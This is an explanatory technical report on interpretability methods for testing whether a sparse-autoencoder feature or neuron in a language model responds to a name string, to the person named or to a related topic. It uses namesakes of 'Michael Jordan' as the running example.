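# Does a feature respond to a name or to the person named? Testing name-token and referent features in language models

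## The question and the background it needs

Interpretability research studies how a neural network gets from its input to its output by examining the numbers in between. In large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, much of that work consists of finding features. A feature is a direction in the model's internal numbers, or sometimes a single unit, whose activity researchers read as the signal of one thing: Arabic script, a bug in computer code, a famous person. With people this reading runs into a difficulty, because people mostly turn up in text under their names, and a name is not a person. Consider the string "Jordan" in four sentences:

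- After a sixth title with the Chicago Bulls, Jordan retired for the second time.
- In Berkeley's statistics department, Jordan trained a generation of machine-learning researchers.
- In the boxing film *Creed*, Jordan plays the son of Apollo Creed.
- South of Syria lies the kingdom of Jordan.

The first sentence is about Michael Jordan the basketball player, the second about the statistician Michael I. Jordan, the third about the actor Michael B. Jordan and the fourth about a country. Suppose a feature that a researcher has labelled "Michael Jordan" fires on "Jordan" in the first sentence, meaning that its value there is well above zero. It may be responding to the six letters, in which case it will fire on all four sentences. It may be responding to the player, in which case it should fire on his nickname, "His Airness", but stay at zero on the other three sentences. Or it may be responding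 to basketball, in which case it would also fire on a sentence about LeBron James. The researcher cannot tell which reading is right from the first sentence, or from any number of further sentences like it.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token position at a time and does much of the recall of facts. Neither part replaces the list. Each reads it and adds something to it, and the running total at a token position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as

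$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. (They omit a normalisation step.)

So "Jordan" starts out with the same numbers in all four sentences, and later layers have to use the surrounding words to distinguish the player from the country. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) saw this happen with "Georgia" in Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta. Mentions of the country and the US state are mixed together at layer 0 and clearly separated by layer 8.

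Models of this kind process text from left to right, so only the words before a name can affect how the model represents it. That is why each of the four sentences puts its clue before the name. If they had all begun with "Jordan", the model's activations at that word would have been identical, and a feature that fired on one would have fired on all of them. For a two-word name, the layers must also combine "Michael" and "Jordan" before any feature can depend on the pair.

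The MLP contains neurons, single units that each compute one number. Many neurons fire on several unrelated things, which makes it harder to find a Jordan signal in any one of them. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model encodes more things than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions instead of a neuron each. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis.

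### Sparse autoencoders

To recover such directions, researchers train a second network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations of the first. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the company Anthropic, with dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. The encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, here the residual stream at one token, into feature values:

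$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its value:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

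Training minimises the average, over a great many activations, of

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \|\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{dec}}_{\cdot,i}\|_2$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many or strong features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

For example, suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the dictionary has three features, and $\mathbf{x} = (3, 1)$. The encoder weights are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(-1, 1)$, with biases $-1$, $-1$ and $0$. Before the ReLU, the three features are $3 - 1 = 2$, $2 - 1 = 1$ and $-3 + 1 = -2$, so after it their values are 2, 1 and 0. If the decoder directions of the two active features are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the decoder bias is zero, the reconstruction is $2 \cdot (1, 0) + 1 \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)$. The squared error is $0.4^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.2$. Both directions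 have length 1, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty is $0.1 \cdot (2 + 1) = 0.3$ and the total loss is 0.5.

The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had millions of features, but on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. Their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) defines a related tool, the transcoder, which uses sparse features to approximate an MLP's output from its input.

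These equations give a feature a value, such as 2 for feature 1 in the toy case, but no label. A person or a language model writes the label afterwards, by reading the texts on which the feature fires most strongly and describing what they have in common. In the automated version that Barez and colleagues describe, another model then uses the label to predict the feature's values on new text, and better predictions earn the label a higher score. This check is sensible, but it would do little to distinguish the label "the words Michael Jordan" from "the basketball player Michael Jordan". In ordinary text most occurrences of "Michael Jordan" mean the player, and most texts about the player call him Jordan, so the two labels predict nearly the same values.

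### Name-token, referent and topic features

A name-token feature fires on a particular string of tokens, whoever or whatever it names. A referent feature fires on any mention or picture of one particular person or thing, the bearer of the name, in whatever form. A topic feature fires on subject matter that goes with a person or thing, such as basketball, whether or not anybody means that person. Pure specimens would behave like this:

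| Text | Name-token feature, "Jordan" | Referent feature, the player | Topic feature, basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a sixth title with the Chicago Bulls, Jordan retired | fires | fires | fires |
| South of Syria lies the kingdom of Jordan | fires | no | no |
| His Airness bought a house in Florida | no | fires | no |
| LeBron James missed two free throws | no | no | fires |

The name-token feature fires in the second row because the country's name is the same string.

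Real models contain features near the name-token pole and features well away from it, sometimes active on the same word. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt in which John says he wants to be alone, and had it complete how John feels. One active feature fires on the word "alone". Another fires when someone expresses a wish to be alone, however they word it. This second feature was one of the two that most affected the answer "sad", while the first was not, even though it was among the most active on the prompt. For people, *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports a neuron close to the referent pole, which stays top-ranked for most spellings of "Barack Obama".

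Other published cases fall in between. Templeton and colleagues report that features for Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart and others are active on descriptions of those people and on relevant historical context. Activity on the descriptions suggests a referent feature, while activity on the historical context suggests a topic feature. Most of the snippets they print contain the surname, so the snippets alone are also consistent with a name-token feature.

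A less clear-cut example is a Stanford NLP feature whose label begins "specific names and categories related to sports figures". The first texts on its list name Michael Jordan, Serena Williams, LeBron James and Beyoncé, but they also all make comparisons. One compares the emergence of money in ancient civilisations to Jordan revolutionising basketball, and another compares single-cell sequencing to LeBron James analysing the court. A feature for strained comparisons to celebrities would fit these texts at least as well as the label does.

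*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measures how closely a feature is tied to particular tokens by the share of its total activation that falls on its top 30 tokens. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of the top-ranked features had a share above one half. These percentages come from a study of reasoning and are weak evidence about features for people, but they show that features can be tied to tokens to different degrees. A high share also doesn't rule out a referent feature, since even a perfect referent feature for Jordan would score high on ordinary text because most texts call him Jordan.

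Which features appear also depends on the dictionary's size. Barez and colleagues give the example of a muddled "bank" feature that, in a larger SAE, splits either into features for investment banks and river banks or into detectors for the token "bank" in any context. Some people may have no feature of their own. Templeton and colleagues point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. A model could likewise represent the statistician Jordan by combining features for a name, a profession and a field.

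### Two senses of "represents the referent"

In this line of work, a feature represents the referent if it fires for the bearer of the name across surface forms (spellings, scripts, pictures) and if the effects of turning it up or down also follow the bearer across those forms. Barez and colleagues define a feature as both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it, and *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) likewise requires a representation to have causal effects. If a feature fired on every mention of Jordan but removing it changed nothing, it would be useful for detecting mentions of him but would not be evidence of how the model produces text about him.

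Philosophers ask the stronger question of whether the model's words or states refer to the man himself. Mandelkern and Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), argue that the words can. They start from semantic externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head, such as how a community uses it. If a model belongs to a community that uses "Peano" for the mathematician Peano, then its "Peano" refers to him, however little information about him it holds. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects by citing a condition from Saul Kripke, one of externalism's founders, that whoever borrows a name must intend to use it as others do. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) defends the claim that even n-gram models, which work from counts of short word sequences, produce meaningful text.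 That claim makes inner features look even less relevant.

Experiments on features will not settle this dispute, because whether a model can refer to a person is almost entirely separate from what its features respond to. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model that has only name-token features can still refer to Jordan when it prints his name. If reference requires an intention, even a perfect Jordan feature does not supply one. This report therefore uses "referent feature" only in the weaker sense, to describe when a feature fires and what effects it has.

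### What a wrong label costs

The weaker question matters in practice because people want to act on the labels. When Anthropic announced the Claude 3 Sonnet features, it suggested that such techniques might help to monitor models, steer them or remove dangerous subject matter. Barez and colleagues describe monitors that raise an alert when unexpected features activate. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) presents PISCES, a method that edits a model's weights to remove a concept such as Harry Potter. PISCES identifies the features that encode the concept, finds the MLP weight vectors that activate them, and rewrites those vectors with the features ablated. The later steps depend on having identified the right features.

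Suppose an engineer uses a feature labelled "Michael Jordan" to remove what a model says about the basketball player. If it is a name-token feature, the edit also affects what the model says about the statistician, the actor and perhaps the country Jordan, while the model may still give facts about the player when a prompt describes him without naming him. If it is a topic feature, the edit impairs what the model says about basketball.

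Work on unlearning, which retrains a model to forget something, shows the second half of that failure. Maharjan and Liu (2026), in *ShadowBench*, tested models on multiple-choice questions that identify a person only by description and ask for another fact about them. The open model Qwen3-8B got all of the selected questions right before unlearning. After unlearning with one standard method, the overlap between its answers and the correct text fell from 0.31 to 0.11 on questions that used the name, but it still got 64.9% of the description questions right. The leakage rate, which tracks how often the model's written reasoning reconstructs the forgotten person's identity, was 92.2%. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) reports a similar weakness in Llama-3.1-8B. When the prompt left out the usual name, models treated with several existing methods stayed close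 to the original. These methods do not edit a labelled feature, so the figures do not carry over directly, but any edit that really targets the name risks the same failure.

The opposite error, catching namesakes, is easy to introduce when choosing a target. *CodeUnlearn* (2024) used the first name "Julien" as a test case for removing personal information. As the researchers removed more of the model's internal codes, its performance declined on "Julien" but stayed relatively stable on other text. The removal worked by that measure, but a first name alone doesn't distinguish one Julien from another.

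## Setting up the test: rival readings, layer, position and scores

A test of a feature has five steps:

1. Choose the feature, and keep a record of the texts that led to it.
2. Write down the rival readings and what each one predicts.
3. Decide at which layer and which token to read the feature's value.
4. Build texts on which the readings disagree.
5. Count how often the feature fires on each kind of text, and compare the rates.

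Software can do part of this. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a forum post on the small open model Gemma-2-2B, describes a pipeline that writes prompts with the same concept in different contexts, then groups features by how they respond. A person only checks the list of concepts.

### The feature and its rival readings

Most searches for a person's feature begin with whatever is most active on texts about that person. For neurons, *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* uses prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". It takes each neuron's value at the last token of the name and converts it to $z$, the number of standard deviations above that neuron's average on 399 generic prompts. The neuron's stability score is

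$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{(\text{standard deviation of } z) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron with $z$ values of 8, 9 and 10 on three prompts scores about $81/0.82 \approx 99$. One with values of 3, 9 and 15 has the same mean but scores only $81/4.9 \approx 17$.

A high score shows that a neuron responds strongly and steadily to a name, but not whether it is a name-token neuron or a referent neuron, because every prompt about Trump contains the words "Donald Trump". The search also keeps the best of a very large number of neurons, so that neuron's values on the search prompts probably overstate how strongly and steadily it responds in general. The test therefore needs new texts.

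For Michael Jordan there are four readings to separate, because a name-token feature may depend on "Jordan" alone or on the pair "Michael Jordan". They predict the following:

| Text | String "Jordan" | Full name "Michael Jordan" | Bearer: the player | Topic: basketball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Chicago Bulls drafted Michael Jordan | fires | fires | fires | fires |
| The co-owner of a NASCAR team, Michael Jordan | fires | fires | fires | no |
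| After a sixth title with the Chicago Bulls, Jordan | fires | no | fires | fires |
| In Berkeley's statistics department, Michael Jordan | fires | fires | no | no |
| South of Syria lies the kingdom of Jordan | fires | no | no | no |
| His Airness bought a house in Florida | no | no | fires | no |
| LeBron James missed two free throws | no | no | no | fires |

Any two columns differ in at least two rows. The top row, where all four columns agree, shows the kind of text that fills most lists of a feature's strongest examples.

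### How the layers join "Michael" and "Jordan"

Which of these patterns a feature can show depends on whether it comes before or after the layers that combine the two names.

The most detailed account of how they do so is *Fact Finding*, a 2023 series of posts by researchers at Google DeepMind. They studied Pythia 2.8B, an open model that is small by today's standards, using prompts of the form "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", preceded by an example about golf. They kept 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. The process they describe runs as follows:

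1. The model looks up a vector, the embedding, for each token separately.
2. In layers 0 and 1, attention heads at "Jordan" look back and copy the embedding of "Michael" into the residual stream at "Jordan". The copy occupies different directions from the surname's own embedding, which keeps "Duncan" the first name distinct from "Duncan" the surname.
3. The MLPs of layers 2 to 6 turn this combination into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the athlete's sport.
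4. From about layer 16, attention heads at the end of the prompt copy the sport from the "Jordan" position and raise the probability of "basketball".

When the researchers replaced the output of every attention head from layer 2 onwards with its average, accuracy fell only slightly. When they did the same to layer 0 or layer 1, accuracy collapsed. By layer 6, a classifier built from the weights of one head in layer 16 identified the athlete's sport at the final token of the name with about 90% accuracy. For athletes with two-token names, replacing the first two layers with the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname reduced accuracy modestly.

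The study covers only sports, and a model could represent "plays basketball" at "Jordan" without having a feature for the man. The study is more useful here for showing when the model combines the tokens of a name, and what a feature can do before and after that point.

A neuron can easily detect a single two-token name. Let $m$ be 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and let $j$ be 1 if the surname is Jordan and 0 otherwise. Then $\mathrm{ReLU}(m + j - 1)$, a logical AND over the name tokens, is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. This neuron matches the full-name reading, so it would fire equally on the statistician Michael Jordan and the basketball player Michael Jordan.

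Difficulties start when the neuron has to serve two athletes. Suppose its input is still a sum of name tokens, and it should fire on Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. Write $a$ for the contribution of a first name, $b$ for that of a surname and $c$ for the bias. Firing on both athletes means that $a_M + b_J + c$ and $a_T + b_D + c$ are both above zero. But

$$(a_M + b_D + c) + (a_T + b_J + c) = (a_M + b_J + c) + (a_T + b_D + c) > 0$$

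so at least one bracket on the left is above zero too, and the neuron fires on Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. For example, contributions of 1 from each of the four names and a bias of $-1$ give a value of 1 for all four combinations. Changing the contributions to 2 for Michael, 0 for Jordan, 0 for Tim and 2 for Duncan silences Tim Jordan, at $-1$, but raises Michael Duncan to 3. The same argument covers an SAE feature, since the encoder also adds up its inputs before the ReLU. If a feature in the first layers seems to stand for a group of people, recombined names are a cheap way to expose it.

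In the third post, the researchers at Google DeepMind tested two accounts of how the MLPs get around this. On the simpler one, single-step detokenization, many neurons each perform an AND for their own set of athletes, and their misfires cancel out because the sets differ. (Detokenization means turning tokens into a representation of the word or name they make up.) Its predictions failed:

- The MLPs should work in parallel, but cutting the connections between them did clear damage, especially the connections from layer 2.
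- A neuron that detects Michael Jordan should matter equally for every fact about him. Across nine facts, the effects of removing single neurons were almost uncorrelated, except between the year of his NBA draft and the year of an Olympics.
- The neurons that feed the layer-16 head should compute the AND themselves. In the median case they accounted for only about 23% of it.

For the last of these measurements the researchers used the non-linear excess, which is also handy for testing a Jordan feature. With $f$ as the feature's average value,

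$$E = f(\text{Michael Jordan}) - f(\text{other first name, Jordan}) - f(\text{Michael, other surname}) + f(\text{neither})$$

$E$ is zero if the effects of the two names on the feature add, positive if the feature needs both names to respond, and negative if either name alone is enough. With invented averages of 5, 1, 0.5 and 0, $E$ is 3.5, and the string "Jordan" explains little of the response.

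On the other account, hash and lookup, the early MLPs scramble the sum so that names with a token in common no longer resemble each other, and later MLPs map the scrambled vectors to facts. One neuron could then fire on Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan but not on Tim Jordan. The evidence was mixed. The MLP outputs went 60% to 70% of the way towards losing the additive structure, compared with 20% to 40% in randomly initialised MLPs. But pure scrambling should leave the athlete's sport unreadable in the early layers, and it became readable fairly smoothly from the start. The researchers judged the single-step account clearly false. They also judged the strong form of hashing false, but thought hashing might be partly true. They thought they had mostly failed to work out what the neurons do.

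They did find one neuron with an obvious role, in layer 5. It is more active on the names of baseball players than on those of other athletes. In a random pair of one baseball player and one other athlete, it is more active on the baseball player's name about 89% of the time. It also fires on the word "External" in "External Links". So something close to a topic feature can respond to a bare name with no mention of baseball around it. A test of a Jordan feature therefore needs controls that include the names of other basketball players as well as general text about basketball.

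### Later work on words and names

Later studies support the broad order of events, in which attention copies information and an MLP then combines it. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose detokenization as the first of four stages that they observe across several model families. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, examined it more closely in Llama-2 7B. They took single-token words, split each in two, and measured how close the model came to its usual representation of the word. "Po" and "or" came out close to "poor", but "err" and "or" came out far from "error".

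They then copied activations from successful runs into failed ones. When the two words shared their second piece, copying the layer-1 attention output closed 53% of the gap to the successful word. When the words shared their first piece, copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, and copying the layer-1 MLP output closed 53%. So attention brings the earlier piece over, and the MLP combines it with the later one. Busigin and Pinter found both stages in twelve models. Models with rotary position encoding, which represents how far apart two tokens are, needed 1 to 5 layers, while models that learn a vector for each absolute position needed 5 to 10.

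They could only use words that have a single-token form, which excludes most full names. The evidence for full names is less direct. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers to recover the current token and its neighbours from the activations of two Llama models. The classifiers' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of subjects such as "Star Wars", but not at "Star", probably because the model overwrites the separate tokens with something that stands for the whole.

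Name-token features may remain alongside referent features after that point. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, found information about both meaning and spelling in the activations of Llama-2 7B. Sums such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing were correct up to 80% of the time when they first transformed the activations with the weights of attention heads that copy word meanings, compared with 47% on the raw activations. They extracted spelling information in a similar way, using the weights of heads that copy exact tokens. A name-token feature and a referent feature could therefore be active on the same "Jordan" in the same layer.

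How famous the person is also matters. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, trained models to write out a full name using only the activations at its last token. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, but one of them reproduced only 9% of arbitrary three-token sequences. How common a name was in the training data mattered more than how many tokens it had. For a little-known person, the activations at the last token of the name may not hold the whole name, so a procedure that works for Michael Jordan may fail.

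It is still unclear whether the MLPs look names up. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) found that for 85% of the words they examined, an MLP wrote the whole word's concept into the residual stream before the word became readable there. They interpret this as retrieval from an inner lexicon. Busigin and Pinter object that scaling the layer-1 MLP output changed the result smoothly, with no step at which an entry was retrieved. The test of a Jordan feature doesn't depend on who is right, because in both accounts the joined representation is at the last token.

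### Choosing the layer

Each SAE or neuron belongs to a particular layer, so choosing a layer mostly means choosing which features to test. The main risk is choosing a layer that is too early, because the first layers mostly process nearby tokens and the words that identify which Jordan is meant may be further back. In the fifth *Fact Finding* post, researchers at Google DeepMind compared the residual stream at a token in a long text with the residual stream at the same token when the model saw only the last few tokens. The two were similar in the earliest layers and gradually became less similar up to about layer 10.

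So a feature from layer 2 may respond the same way to the player and the statistician even though the model distinguishes them later, as Llama-2 7B does with the two Georgias by layer 8. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* reports the top-ranked neuron for each of 200 people and places in the open model Qwen2.5-7B, and 99% of these neurons are in layers 0 to 5 out of 28, so their steady response to a name is not evidence that they can distinguish two people who share it.

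Very late layers have the opposite problem. They prepare the next token, so a feature there may reflect what the model is about to print instead of the person just mentioned. Kaplan and colleagues found that whole words usually became readable after 3 to 5 layers and faded later, and Morand and colleagues recovered names best from the middle layers. So the middle of the model is a sensible place to start, with an earlier and a later layer for comparison.

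### Choosing the token

The last token of the name is the usual choice, for good reason. The heads that read out the sport in Pythia mostly attend there, and Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, likewise describe heads that copy whole words by attending to the ends of multi-token words. It is still worth checking how the tokenizer splits the name. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) found that the tokenizer of one open model, Aya-Expanse-32B, has a single token for only 20,020 of 497,583 first names (4%), so the last token of most of these names is a fragment.

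There are exceptions. *Fact Finding* suggests that the model may identify some athletes with long names before the final token, for example after four tokens out of five. For one-token subjects, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports a stronger causal effect at the token just after the subject in all the models it compares. A feature that doesn't fire on "Jordan" may therefore fire one token later.

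Morand and colleagues found that averaging over all tokens of a name made its spelling easier to recover but made facts, such as the country a landmark is in, harder to recover. Averaging is therefore poorly suited to a test meant to separate the bearer of a name from the string.

Descriptions have no name token, so a researcher has to choose where to read the feature. One option is the description's last token, by which point the model has processed all of it. Another is to take the feature's highest value anywhere in the description, but the feature then has more chances to fire by accident in a longer description. If it misfires independently on 1% of tokens, it will misfire at least once in a 20-token description about 18% of the time. The researcher has to apply the same rule to every group of texts, and the descriptions need to be of similar length across groups.

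### Building the texts

The clue to which person is meant has to come first, as in the four opening sentences about Jordan. The value of a result also depends largely on the choice of controls. Some texts about namesakes should use the full name "Michael Jordan", to test whether the feature responds to the full name. Texts about other players should include some about players closely associated with Jordan, such as his Chicago teammate Scottie Pippen. If the only other player tested were LeBron James, a feature for the Chicago Bulls of the 1990s would not activate on those texts and could be mistaken for a feature for Jordan.

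The descriptions should cover different parts of the player's life, including some unrelated to basketball. The model should also be able to identify the player from each description when asked. If it can't, the feature's failure to activate on that description is only weak evidence about what the feature responds to.

### Scoring the result

Two conditional rates give a first summary:

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{bearer present} \mid \text{feature fires}), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = P(\text{feature fires} \mid \text{bearer present})$$

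In machine learning these are precision and recall. (In medical statistics, "specificity" instead means the share of negative cases that test negative.) Sakata and colleagues applied similar measures to clusters of name mentions in five models and got values from 0.66 to 0.9, but those values are for whole representations, not single features.

Suppose a researcher tests a feature labelled "Michael Jordan" and gets these counts. All figures in this example are invented.

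| Texts | Fires on | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Name the player | 45 of 50 | 0.90 |
| Name another Jordan | 6 of 150 | 0.04 |
| Describe the player without the name | 30 of 50 | 0.60 |
| About other basketball players | 10 of 50 | 0.20 |

The feature fires on 91 texts, and the player is present in 75 of them, so specificity is $75/91 = 0.82$. He is present in 100 texts overall, so sensitivity is $75/100 = 0.75$. Both numbers depend on the mixture of texts. If there were 500 texts about other players instead of 50, and the feature still fired on them at a rate of 0.20, specificity would fall to $75/181 = 0.41$.

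Differences between the rates avoid this problem, and each of them addresses one rival reading:

- **Bearer selectivity** is the rate on the player's name minus the rate on other Jordans: $0.90 - 0.04 = 0.86$. A pure "Jordan" feature would score about zero.
- **Dependence on the name** is the rate on the player's name minus the rate on descriptions of him: $0.90 - 0.60 = 0.30$. A pure referent feature would score about zero, and a pure name-token feature close to 1.
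- **Margin over topic** is the rate on descriptions minus the rate on other basketball players: $0.60 - 0.20 = 0.40$. Neither group contains "Jordan", so the string cannot help. A pure basketball feature would score about zero if the descriptions mention basketball.

The results rule out the string reading. They also rule out the full-name reading, provided that 50 of the 150 namesake texts call the statistician "Michael Jordan", because even if all six misfires were on those 50 texts, the rate would be only 0.12. This feature is best described as a referent feature that responds more reliably to the name than to descriptions and also responds somewhat to basketball.

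With groups of 50, the estimated differences are rough. If the texts are independent, the 95% interval is about 0.14 to 0.46 for dependence on the name and 0.22 to 0.58 for the margin over topic. Fifty texts written from five templates carry less information than fifty independent texts.

Sensitivity also depends on who writes the texts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling those on which a feature fires, then measured how often the feature fired on the new ones. Many features with clear labels scored low. But if all the original texts contain "Jordan", the new ones probably will too, and a name-token feature could get a perfect score.

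### The firing threshold

Each count above rests on a decision about how high a value must be to count as firing. Zero is the natural cut-off for an SAE feature, while many neurons have no natural cut-off. Suppose that the counts above used a threshold of 1, and that the researcher tries two others on the same texts:

| Threshold | Player named | Other Jordans | Player described | Other players | Bearer selectivity | Dependence on name | Margin over topic |
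|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 of 50 | 60 of 150 | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 45 of 50 | 6 of 150 | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 40 of 50 | 0 of 150 | 5 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.08 |

At a threshold of 0, the feature looks much like a basketball feature, since it fires on 70% of texts about other players. At a threshold of 4, it looks tied to the name, but only where the name refers to the player. Specificity doesn't help in choosing the right threshold, because it rises steadily from 0.50 to 0.98 as the threshold increases.

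Published methods set the threshold in different ways. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) finds that the most reliable signs of a concept lie among its very highest activations, and tunes a threshold for each concept to balance precision and recall. This suits a detector, but in a test of what a feature responds to, tuning on ordinary text would favour a high threshold, because most mentions of Jordan use his name. That would bias the test towards concluding that the feature depends on the name. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) instead uses one threshold for a whole SAE, the median of all positive activations across its features. This keeps experimenters from adjusting the threshold to favour one reading, but a feature whose activations are usually small will appear inactive.

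It is safest to set the threshold on separate texts that contain equal numbers of named and unnamed mentions, and to report the rates at several other thresholds. If the conclusion changes with the threshold, as it does here, the weak and strong activations need separate labels.

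## One name, several bearers

The most direct way to test a feature labelled "Michael Jordan" is to keep the name and change the person it refers to. A feature that depends only on the string will fire just as often on the player's namesakes. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads pick up cues from context, similarly uses ambiguous words so that the context can change while the token stays fixed.

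Even if a feature responds differently to the player than to a namesake, it may be responding to the surrounding words that show which Jordan the text means, instead of to the player himself.

### Writing the prompts

The cleanest prompts differ in a single phrase before the name:

- The shooting guard Michael Jordan
- The statistician Michael Jordan
- The actor Michael Jordan

Writers usually give the statistician and the actor a middle initial. The test has to leave it out, since "Michael I. Jordan" is a different string from "Michael Jordan", but without it the model may take all three men for the player. Even a perfect referent feature for the player would then fire on the statistician, because the model had misidentified him. Researchers can therefore ask the model after each prompt what the man is known for, and drop the prompts where it answers wrongly.

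Language models can confuse people who share a name. Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, gave models documents about several people with one name and asked questions such as "Where was Michael Jordan educated?" The leading models of the time often merged facts about different people. Lee and colleagues found their namesakes through Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which are also a good source of test names. Names that only partly overlap, such as Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, need the same kind of texts. Each language needs its own set of texts, because some languages spell the country Jordan and the surname differently.

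The basketball player is by far the best-known Michael Jordan, so a referent feature for him may well fire on the name alone. Firing therefore counts against the referent reading only when the text rules him out.

In ordinary writing, the clue to which person is meant often comes after the name, as in "Michael Jordan, who teaches statistics at Berkeley", so a left-to-right model processes the name without it. One remedy is to give the model the whole sentence twice and measure the feature at the name in the second copy. But a doubled sentence is odd input, and a feature at the second "Jordan" may respond to the repetition. Another remedy is to add a fixed ending such as "This text is about Jordan" and measure the feature there. Either way, all groups of texts need the same treatment, and a smaller set of prompts with the clue before the name is a useful check.

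### How well whole activations separate namesakes

Sakata and colleagues used the doubled sentence in the broadest study of namesakes, from which the example of the two Georgias comes. They took 164,516 sentences from ZELDA, a dataset that labels each name with the person, place or thing it means. The sentences mention 7,877 such entities. Among the names, 602 are ambiguous, and these have 1,386 bearers between them. The five models were GPT-2, Llama-2 in two sizes (7B and 13B), Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, all small by current standards. For each model and layer, the procedure was as follows:

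1. Give the model the sentence twice and take the activation at the last token of the name in the second copy.
2. Reduce it to 20 numbers with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. The labels here are the entities.
3. Average the vectors of each entity's mentions to get its centre.
4. Assign every mention to the nearest centre. The mentions nearest to entity $e$'s centre form its cluster.

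Let $K_e$ be that cluster, $C_e$ the set of true mentions of $e$, and $\hat e$ the entity with the most mentions in the cluster. Then

$$\text{purity}(e) = \frac{|K_e \cap C_{\hat e}|}{|K_e|}, \qquad \text{inverse purity}(e) = \frac{|K_e \cap C_e|}{|C_e|}$$

Purity falls when a cluster contains several entities, and inverse purity falls when an entity's mentions end up in other clusters. Suppose the player has ten mentions and the statistician has five. If nine of the player's mentions and two of the statistician's fall nearest to the player's centre, the purity of the player's cluster is $9/11 = 0.82$ and its inverse purity is $9/10 = 0.90$. The statistician's cluster holds the other three mentions of the statistician and one of the player, so its purity is $3/4 = 0.75$ and its inverse purity is $3/5 = 0.60$. Weighted by size, both measures average 0.80, and so does their harmonic mean,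 the F1 score.

Some names are more ambiguous than others. Sakata and colleagues measured this by the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of a name's occurrences that refer to bearer $i$. In their data "Ohio" means the state 198 times and the Ohio River 12 times, which gives an entropy of 0.22 with natural logarithms. "Oxford" means the city 26 times, the university 13 times, and a town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency 6 times each, which gives 1.20. They plotted F1 against entropy and used the area under the curve as the overall score.

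Each of the five models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 at its best layer. Llama-2 7B's score rose from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.87 at layer 8. A low score is expected at layer 0 because every "Georgia" has the same vector there. A baseline that gave each name one fixed random vector scored 0.375, almost the same as layer 0.

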